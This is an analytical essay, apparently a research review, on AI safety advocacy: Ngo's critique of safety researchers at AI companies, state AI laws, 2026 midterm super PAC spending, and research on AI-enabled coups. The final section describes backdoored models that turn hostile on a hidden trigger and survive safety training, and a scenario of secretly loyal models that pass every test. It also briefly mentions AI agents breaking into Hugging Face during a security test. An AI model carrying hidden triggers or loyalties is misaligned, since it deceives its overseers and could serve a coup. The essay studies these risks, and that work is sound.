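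Ngo reads Anthropic's first paper as an attempt to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant so that researchers would have something to align. He finds it absurd to call building the predecessor of Claude a direct attack on the alignment problem. He also objects that "harmless" quickly came to cover offensive or politically sensitive speech, so that controlling opinion was treated as safety. The published papers support his description of the work. He also claims that Anthropic now relies on AI so heavily that it can't reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it, but this is only his impression. He is a former OpenAI employee and never worked at Anthropic.

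### Compared with what?

Capabilities could have pulled ahead of alignment without anyone reasoning badly. A simpler explanation is that they were much easier to advance, especially while models were weak. Telling the world that AI will be enormously powerful also attracts people who want that power.

Headcounts give this some support. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* generously estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked full-time on technical safety research, compared with perhaps 100,000 working on AI. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 staff were on the team studying how to align more capable systems. Ngo would answer that he is talking about a few people in unusually influential positions, and that the figure of seven excludes safety-minded staff who were building products.

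*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects to the word "pessimization". Activists face strong opposition, make mistakes and attract opportunists, so their causes often go badly without any special mechanism. The essay also argues that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that never err. An environmental group fighting an oil refinery may need allies who simply dislike noise, and later find the same allies blocking a solar farm. If people can dismiss every failed effort as pessimization, those who did nothing will look wise. Ngo agreed that the word could demoralise people, and said it would count against the concept if he never described its mechanisms more precisely.

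Whether the safety community did harm depends on what one compares it with. The scores below are invented.

| | Alignment progress | Capabilities progress | Alignment per 100 points of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety community | 2 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Safety researchers join AI companies | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Safety researchers stay outside | 9 | 80 | about 11 |

Compared with a world that never had a safety community, the researchers who join the companies add 20 points to capabilities and only 8 to alignment. Yet the ratio of alignment to capabilities ends up four times as high, because alignment started from almost nothing. The researchers would still have done slightly better to stay outside. Critics of Ngo tend to compare the world with the safety field to a world without it, while he and his defenders compare what the field's members did with what they could have done instead.

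Nobody has real figures for the table. Ngo says he can't estimate them reliably and doesn't need to, since his main evidence is about how people reasoned. That evidence is a fair basis for arguing that they deceived themselves, but pessimization is a claim about results, and he can't establish it without some version of the comparison he declines to make.

The most useful reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI at tasks too hard for people to check. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, so he would rethink his career if they were proven to have done harm, but he wasn't persuaded that they had. He noted that today's models write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor and mostly don't do the damage they could, and he thinks safety work deserves some of the credit. He also defended RLHF as the right thing to test first,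 because researchers can't tell whether a complicated method works until they know how well a simple one does.

Ngo replied that much of the good news was luck. Marks had compared some safety work to making weapons more accurate, which spares civilians but also makes an army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it by imagining a movement to prevent the First World War whose leaders took jobs in weapons laboratories, and whose success there set off a wave of military spending. Each leader might still save lives at work, but the movement could no longer tell its sincere members from the others.

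Others have grown more hopeful about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. If Dalrymple is right, the researchers who worked on real models may have been more useful than Ngo allows, but a change in one expert's estimate can't show who caused the improvement.

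### A safer company at the front

Many of Ngo's readers think it is good that Anthropic exists, even if it sped up AI development. They argue that some company was going to lead the field, and that Anthropic has done more alignment work than its likely replacement would have and might support a pause. Ngo fears that this reasoning is circular. It holds that Anthropic needs influence because its intentions are good, so it can't risk slowing down, and so the benefits of its influence always lie in the future. He would feel better about the company if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

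A company that holds back alone gives up influence and may not gain time, as in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of starting a race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. The race began within months anyway, and a commenter pointed out that if Anthropic had released its chatbot, Claude might now be the household name and Amodei might have more sway with politicians.

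The researchers Ngo admires had a plan with problems of its own. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and early contributor to LessWrong, reminded him that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had for years intended to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given the institute more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan. Ngo replied that the plan would at least have done less harm if it failed, because it began with theory and not with expensive computers. He is right that theory is safer to get wrong. But this small group hoped to design a machine that would decide humanity's future, and they had thought even less than the companies about who would authorise them or stop them. Early rationalists are therefore a poor model for handling power, however clearly they thought about AI.

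### Ngo's remedies and the reply that they are naive

Ngo wants people to choose as if many others will copy them, which would rule out joining a bad organisation merely to soften its effects. He also wants them to say in advance what would change their minds, admit it when events prove them wrong, and be willing to give up money and prestige. He compares someone who claims to speed AI up safely with an investor who sees a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

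Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, thinks this asks too much of most people. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, and chose not to publish or pursue them. The group received almost no credit, and for a time it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for leaving OpenAI and warning the public, won attention partly because he had worked there, and would have had a smaller audience if he had been wise enough never to join.

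Kulveit also doubts that people can resist money and status for long by willpower. He thinks most people's beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, rather than that they knowingly choose to do harm for a salary, and that intelligent people just produce better excuses. He would rather change what the field rewards. Ngo answered that he is mainly trying to reach a small group that can already resist, and that the early rationalists show how quickly such a group can gain influence. Ngo's answer depends on exceptional people, which is odd because he had just described how exceptional people fooled themselves.

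Another reader, responding in September 2026, agreed that the field had been politically naive but said that Ngo's remedy repeats the mistake. The reader argued that new norms for a small intellectual community will do little while governments and investors decide how fast AI advances, and that even a partly captured regulator does more than civil discussion on a blog. Under this reader's proposal, researchers would keep their own standards while other people made the case for their findings to legislators, insurers and executives, with advice from veterans of nuclear safety, biotechnology and financial regulation.

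That division of labour is sensible, but the response includes little about how to hold the political and financial branches accountable. Its proposal gives the researchers authority over those branches, but no reason why people with the money and the contacts would obey them. Ngo has described how researchers lose such arguments inside companies. His critic explains better where decisions get made, but neither has a reliable way to make the decision-makers accountable to the people who understand the danger.

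### What the companies did in 2026

Both sides could cite events from the year, and each could cite something Anthropic did in February 2026. In its 2023 safety policy, the company had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It said that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

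This is the coordination problem again, and the company's reasoning is correct but incomplete. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and this one didn't last until then. Later in the year Ngo made a related complaint about Anthropic's move from holding back to pushing the frontier. He wrote that Amodei had never publicly discussed the original intention and that no employee had publicly resigned over the change.

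Also in February, Anthropic refused to give way to Hegseth over the two military uses of Claude it had ruled out. It said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate basic rights. Ngo, who looks for integrity in people's willingness to stand up to the powerful, counts the refusal as a partial example of it. Employees who had learned only to please powerful people would probably have given in. But the refusal did not require Anthropic to give up its place at the front of the field, whereas a pause would have.

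In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. The executives did not reject their employees' request, but endorsing a slowdown for everyone did not commit any of them to slowing down alone.

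The letter is good evidence that working at an AI company doesn't stop people from worrying, or from saying so when many colleagues do too. It is weaker evidence of independence, because signing it didn't require anyone to refuse work. One response to Ngo suggested pledges that take effect only when enough employees have signed. If 400 researchers promised to stop working on a dangerous project once 300 had joined them, each could sign without the risk of walking out alone. Such a pledge would test their resolve far better than signing a request to the government.

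OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers suggests the opposite. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

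Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, but it can enforce them more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI showed how it had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. The three fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. A researcher who sees colleagues lose their jobs may, like a grantee who depends on one funder, say less to an evaluator, even if OpenAI never meant to frighten anyone.

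On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the commitments the company had dropped in February. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some accelerationists, so they can't all have had the same objection.

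Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, and that careful developers should therefore be at the front. By November Amodei was also proposing laws that would restrain every leading company, including his own. Ngo calls Anthropic's argument "jumping down the slippery slope", by which he means that people decide an outcome is so inevitable that helping it along hardly matters, and then become one of the main forces behind it. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, when he proposed to Musk that someone other than Google should build the technology first.

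### Corruption, selection or competition

Three processes could have produced this record. Researchers may have changed their views after joining, influenced by money, status and colleagues. Or people who disagreed with the companies may have stayed away or left, leaving those who had agreed all along. Or the researchers may have kept their views but been overruled for commercial reasons.

Resignations can change the balance of opinion in a company even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 of its 100 researchers want to slow down and half of those 60 resign, the share who want to slow down falls from 60% to 43%. OpenAI has gone through something like this several times. Amodei and others left to start Anthropic, Christiano and Kokotajlo left later, and Ngo left after the company dissolved a team he worked with. Marks finds Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable when safety staff ask for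 things. He may be right, or the people who found them unreasonable may have left. He conceded that if the leaders had fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer too.

Ngo's account of his own sycophancy is the best evidence of corruption, because he had little reason to invent it. It shows that corruption happens, but one person's account can't show how common it is. As one commenter told him, he has also gained a large and admiring readership by criticising his old employers, so he is rewarded for his present views too.

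Competition is probably the best explanation for the companies' largest decisions, including Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Selection helps explain why so few people inside resisted. Corruption very likely made both worse by supplying good reasons for what the companies already wanted to do. The researchers won some changes, such as DeepMind's greater openness about risk, but there is little sign they made any company give up a lead. Marks himself now thinks joining an AI company to gain political leverage inside it is a weak plan, and he expects employees' influence to shrink quickly as AI takes over more of the research.

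A confidential survey could provide better evidence. It would ask researchers what they believe before they accept a job and every year afterwards, and ask the same questions of similar people who turned down the same offer. If those who joined drift towards their employer's views and the others don't, that would suggest corruption. If the two groups already differ at the start and stay apart, selection is the more likely cause. The survey would have to follow people after they leave, when they no longer need a manager's approval, though many will still own shares.

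The claim that competition forces a company to race needs a different test, which is how the company acts when its rivals can't take advantage of its restraint. If a law made every leading developer wait before using a much stronger model, a company that had been racing only out of necessity should welcome the delay and comply without looking for exceptions. A company that lobbied to weaken the law just before it passed could no longer use competition as its best excuse for racing.

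## What happened when AI safety advocates entered legislation and elections?

Effective altruists first tried to elect one of their own to Congress in 2022, and their candidate lost badly. Since then, safety advocates have helped pass laws in California and New York and helped stop Congress from overriding them, usually alongside allies who had different goals.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran for a new congressional seat in Oregon because he wanted Congress to do more to prevent pandemics. The super PAC Protect Our Future spent more than $11 million to help him. Much of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, before his exchange FTX collapsed. A fund linked to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, added nearly $1 million, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).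 Flynn lost the Democratic primary to Salinas, a state legislator, who led him 41% to 19% in early returns.

Salinas had sponsored a law that gave farmworkers overtime pay, and Oregon's largest union supported her (Stites and Brynelson, 2022, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*). Flynn grew up in the area but had moved back only in 2020, and he had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections.

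*Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, a sympathetic review on the EA Forum, treated most of these weaknesses as avoidable. Its guess was that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a local community and practised speaking to voters. A Democratic organiser from the district replied that people on the forum did not know what the campaign had looked like locally. Flynn's website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, but voters kept asking the organiser what Flynn had actually done. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had more than 750 contributions from within the state.

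The review also identified a mistake some supporters made about probability. A prediction market gave Flynn and Salinas about even odds, and they took this to mean that the race would be very close and that a little more help could decide it. But even odds can also reflect a lack of information. The odds are even whether the final margin is equally likely to fall anywhere within 500 votes either way or anywhere within 10,000. One extra vote has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result in the first case and about a 1 in 20,000 chance in the second.

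Flynn's defeat is the best evidence for the charge that effective altruists are bad at politics. His backers could have learned more from the number of local donors, which was public, than they did from the market. The super PAC then spent over $800,000 attacking Salinas in the last days, and the organiser complained that its advertisements presented a $250 donation from a drug company as if it had financed her campaign. Money could still be useful, though. Bankman-Fried also gave one or two million dollars each to several candidates with more political experience, and some of them had already won their primaries or were likely to, according to the review.

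### Two bills in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and avoid retaliating against whistleblowers. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, according to a press release on the California State Senate website.

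Elon Musk, Hollywood artists, several unions and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies supported California's AI safety bill. Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Roll Call (2024) also lists Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress among the opponents. Zoe Lofgren, one of the eight, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

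The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Legislators can override a veto with two thirds of each house, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The same votes would have been enough for an override in the Senate but six short in the Assembly.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or made important decisions. That objection is weaker against a bill about weapons than against one about hospital software, where it would be a good one. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not use a system registered as high-risk, so the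 developer has to check what the model can do before anyone knows how people will use it.

Nobody outside the governor's office knows how much this argument influenced him compared with the lobbying. KQED reports that many technology companies had spent the year opposing AI rules alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, and that two other broad AI proposals died a month before the veto. The industry was defeating other opponents that summer too. Safety advocates had got a bill through both houses despite opposition from some of the richest companies in the world, so the governor's veto is poor evidence that the advocates were incompetent.

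They also adapted. Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state begin by requiring companies to disclose more. Wiener reworked his next bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, and it makes developers publish their assessments of those risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

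SB 53 requires much less of the companies than SB 1047 would have. A developer that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has mostly complied. But in September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that set out a framework for independent auditors of AI systems. SB 1047 had also called for outside audits, so the advocates regained part of what they had lost two years earlier.

### New York's RAISE Act

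In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Like SB 53, it requires the developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage safety and to report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. Transformer ran the headline that Hochul "guts the RAISE Act".

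Legislators in California and New York were willing to go further than their governors. A company that wants to weaken a bill in the legislature must persuade dozens of members, but once the bill passes it needs to persuade only the governor, who also worries about where companies put their jobs. Still, Hochul signed New York's bill a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws. Advocates who had been defeated in California fifteen months earlier now had laws in two of the country's largest states.

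### The fight over preemption

Congress can override those state laws, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Technology companies argued that they could not follow fifty different sets of rules, and Ted Cruz promoted a version of the clause in the Senate. Its opponents were child-safety campaigners, unions, musicians, Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, and the AI safety groups. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

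The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about children and country musicians, had agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. Her reversal made the clause likely to fail, so senators had little reason to go on record in its favour, and even Cruz voted to remove it. As in Singh's account of coups, people hurried to join the side they expected to win.

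It also makes the safety groups' contribution hard to judge. The clause would probably have failed even without any of the votes they won by their own efforts, so on Dahl's measure their power over the final vote was close to zero. The same was true of almost every other group in the alliance. But the groups mattered collectively, and somebody had to hold the alliance together for several weeks.

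That autumn, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that focused on preemption, according to CFR, the foreign policy think tank.

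Two members of the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, then offered the safety groups a trade in a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. According to *The Flood*, Anton Leicht's essay on AI safety money in politics, Congress would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, make it easier to enforce, and give more money to the government centre that tests AI models. In return, the companies would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

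The main safety groups refused. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is linked to a pro-safety campaign network, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and focused on the dangers of preemption, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks such attacks teach politicians that they will face hostile advertisements if they try a new approach to AI safety.

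Leicht also explains why the groups opposed the draft. They expected growing public worry about AI to bring better offers later. They also owed their earlier success to child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on the most powerful models. Suppose the draft was worth 5 to the safety groups and a later law would be worth 8. If refusing the draft could leave them with nothing, they should refuse only if the chance of getting the later law is above 5/8, or about 63%. That threshold should be higher if companies will release dangerous models in the meantime. But Leicht concedes that the draft was very unlikely to pass anyway, in which case the groups lost little by opposing it, apart from Trahan's goodwill.

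### Rival super PACs and Alex Bores

While Congress argued, both sides were raising money for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, its biggest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, which appeared a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, wants stricter rules.

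Public First also depends on an AI company. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that fight over AI policy, puts Anthropic's donations to Public First's nonprofit arm at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of using safety rules against its competitors could point to these gifts.

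Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward the industry's friends and punish its critics. This method can work without defeating many candidates. Suppose a legislator values keeping her seat 20 times as much as passing a safety rule. She will support the rule as long as doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to her chance of losing. A super PAC that ends one politician's career with television ads may raise her estimate of that added risk above 5 points, along with the estimates of a hundred colleagues.

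Leading the Future chose to make an example of Bores, who was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was over 40% of what the two networks spent on primaries that year. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly.

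Both sides could call the result a success. Leading the Future had defeated Bores with about half as much money as his defenders spent. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors had spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of regulation, and another had won. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leicht thinks that Lasher had been the likely winner from the start and that nobody had convincingly explained what effect the money had.

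Spending $15 million on Bores, who lost, resembled the spending on Flynn in Oregon, but Bores was a sitting legislator who had passed a major AI law, while Flynn was a newcomer voters didn't know. Public First also wanted to show other politicians that they would get help if the industry attacked them. That may have been worth doing even in a race it expected to lose, though $15 million was a lot to spend on it.

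Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primary. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how much voters disliked AI, and that open support from the industry could hurt a candidate.

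### The November 2026 results

Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. The table gives the results that Gage lists for the two networks. It leaves out Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

| Network | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all Republicans) |
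| Public First (pro-safety) | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener (all Democrats); Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer (all Republicans) |

The AI industry's most expensive defeat was Graham's loss in the South Carolina Senate race, where Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Wiener's victory probably annoyed the groups' donors most, because many of them despised him for SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

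Super PACs that wanted more regulation outspent the industry's, which favoured light regulation. Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker of official filings, counts $44.4 million against $27.9 million. The larger figure includes two groups that Gage calls AI populists, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. These groups, funded by teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors, mainly attacked candidates who they said were too close to the industry.

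Afterwards Brad Carson, the leader of Public First, said, "We showed our might." Gage credits the populists with a perfect record because all eleven of their targets lost, but that total counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice, because he was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten actual targets were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, whose defeat can't be explained by a national swing towards his own party.

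Party also explains most of the other results. Predicting that every Democrat in the table would win and every Republican would lose, without considering AI money, would be right for 12 of the 13 candidates. In one Florida district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, the Democrat, won.

Win rates are misleading even in ordinary years. Fairshake told reporters that it had picked the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A better test of any of these groups would compare the candidates it helped with others from the same party in similar districts, but none of the post-election analyses does this.

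Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. *Time*'s Andrew Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centres had helped the Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the win partly to worry about AI. The Republican Sean Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, conceded that his party had lost ground on AI safety. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

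Shakeel Hashim (2026), the editor of Transformer, disagreed in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judging that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll is compatible with his view, because a lifelong Democrat who is furious about data centres can truthfully call them a major factor and still vote as she would have without them. Hashim is probably right about Congress, given how closely the results followed party lines. He also had reason to welcome a more flattering conclusion, since Transformer's main funder pays for AI safety work.

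The election may change AI policy anyway. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after its candidates lose. That could happen even if the money had nothing to do with the losses. He thought a law with mandatory testing, approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption was likely to pass early in 2027. Democrats would need four Republicans to get past a filibuster even if they held the 56 Senate seats he thought possible, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill. If it becomes law, the safety groups will have been right to turn down the Trahan–Obernolte draft.

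### Persuading officials or persuading the public

Until about 2023, most safety advocates preferred to talk to officials privately. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that this wasn't only snobbery, because they also feared that loud warnings would backfire, as Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* did when it helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Private work can also be quick, and a fellow in a senator's office or an analyst with a draft for the White House may change wording that a protest march could not.

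However, an official who adopts a policy on private advice faces no pressure from voters to keep it, so he can drop it just as quietly. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that have power of their own, by which he means people worried about jobs, surveillance, their children and data centres near schools. The safety movement's own protests are small. One outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men.

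Staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit in London, meet lawmakers privately, talk openly about the risk of human extinction from AI, and ask for their public support. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That counts against the old fear that politicians would laugh at anyone who mentioned extinction. But signing a statement carries little risk for a parliamentarian, so it is a much weaker test of support than a recorded vote against party leaders would be. The government had still not introduced a bill.

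Leicht opposes building a mass movement. He told Transformer he was wary of explaining extinction to the "lowest common denominator", and he thinks the safety community's main assets are its credible experts and the vague approval most people already give to regulation. A badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a coalition with many causes to drop extinction once bargaining starts. A 2025 poll partly supports him, because existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the poll, that a concern ranked so low will not reach the agenda unless advocates combine it with others.

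His sharper warning is that opponents will find AI safety organisations easy to describe and attack if all the new money from AI company employees goes through a handful of them. When he wrote *The Flood*, many of those employees were about to become very rich, and only a few safety organisations could spend political donations well. He cites the Bores race as a sign that an opponent can cancel out a large sum with a smaller one. He also says such fights make politicians avoid AI altogether, because any candidate who mentions it may attract millions of dollars of advertising.

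Ngo had made a similar prediction two years earlier and concluded that the community should seek less power. Leicht instead wants donors to fund many groups with different politics, including hawks, free-marketeers and left-wing populists, so that no party gains by attacking AI safety money. This would probably reduce the backlash, but it would not answer the objection that a few rich people have too much influence, because voters would have hardly any politicians to choose from who had not taken the money. Leicht admits that readers may find his plan undemocratic and elitist, but replies that the money is coming whether they like it or not.

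The most successful public campaign of 2026, against data centres, owed little to safety donors or to arguments about extinction. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Andrews promised in her victory speech that local people would decide about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies". Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the computing capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. If even half of that capacity is affected, people who objected to noise and electricity costs will have done more to slow AI down than any legislation the safety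 advocates wrote.

### How much the advocates achieved themselves

Safety advocates had laws in two states within four years of their defeat in Oregon. They switched from backing an unknown candidate to backing sitting legislators, and returned to Sacramento with a bill the governor would sign. Learning from a defeat that quickly suggests some political ability. Their spending on Bores and the four losing Republicans shows that they could still misdirect a lot of money, though industry donors with more experience of elections did no better.

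AI safety advocates' influence is clearest in the state laws. They helped write SB 1047, and neither it nor its successor would have existed in anything like that form without people who worried about catastrophe. Unions and actors supported a bill that others had brought to them. Advocates defended those laws in Congress alongside other groups, and a senator's concern for country singers may have mattered as much as any argument about extinction. In the midterms, advocates were mostly lucky that voters were already angry at the same opponent.

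These allies may want different laws. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds its own power station. A parent who worries about chatbots may be satisfied by age checks. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised anyone who wanted an AI law to prepare for the months just after the midterms, before the next presidential primaries begin. During those months, the companies can offer these concessions and hope that enough of the coalition stops campaigning before anyone insists on inspecting their strongest models.

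## Have effective altruists since developed an account of how AI shifts power?

The unions, parents and neighbours who helped defend state AI laws had leverage because politicians need votes and companies need workers. Since 2025, several researchers in and around effective altruism have studied what would happen if advanced AI removed those needs. Earlier research on AI risk was mostly about whether machines would seek power for themselves. In his book, as Wolfendale recounts it, MacAskill warned that a very capable machine's goals could last forever, whatever they were. The newer research is about which people would choose those goals and whether anyone could stop them.

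### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most direct case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson and MacAskill both work at Forethought, a research institute.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest the opposition and officials to keep working, and any of them might refuse.

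If AI systems can fight, police and administer as well as people can, a ruler could replace everyone who might refuse orders. Armies would have an ordinary reason to begin replacing people, since each will fear a rival whose weapons react faster than human officers can. A soldier's loyalties come from family, training, law and conscience, whereas whom a machine obeys depends on who trains and instructs it. A head of state might openly commission machines that obey only him. The head of an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass every test and behave normally until he needed it.

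80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a career guide that draws mostly on the report, cites an Anthropic experiment as a sign that secret loyalties may be possible. Researchers trained models to behave well until a hidden trigger made them hostile, and this behaviour could survive the usual safety training. The experiment supports only the first step of the scenario, because responding to a trigger is much simpler than serving someone's interests for years in unfamiliar situations.

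Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access to the most capable AI. Once AI systems do most AI research, one company's models might improve much faster than its rivals'. For a time, a handful of insiders could have the equivalent of millions of experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, while everyone else, perhaps including the government, used far weaker systems.

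80,000 Hours describes several ways people might use these advantages. Company insiders could take control through systems that the economy and the army already rely on. A general could turn automated weapons on the government. An elected leader could use surveillance and automated policing to weaken the opposition too gradually for any one step to look like a coup.

Some invented numbers show why it matters how many people a plotter needs. Suppose an unlawful order requires 100 officers, and each refuses with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

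0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If machines do most of the work and the order requires only five officers, the chance is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Real officers don't decide independently. They have similar training, they watch one another, and most want to end up on the winning side. Suppose half the time they all expect the others to obey, so nobody refuses, and the rest of the time each has a 10% chance of refusing. Each officer still refuses 5% of the time on average. But the chance that all obey is about 80% with five officers and about 50% with 100, so the extra officers offer much less protection than they would if they decided independently.

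One refusal may not stop a coup either, because a commander can replace one officer. If stopping the coup takes ten refusals, 100 officers deciding independently would stop it less than 3% of the time. But officers who see someone refuse may be encouraged to refuse too, and none of these calculations includes that effect.

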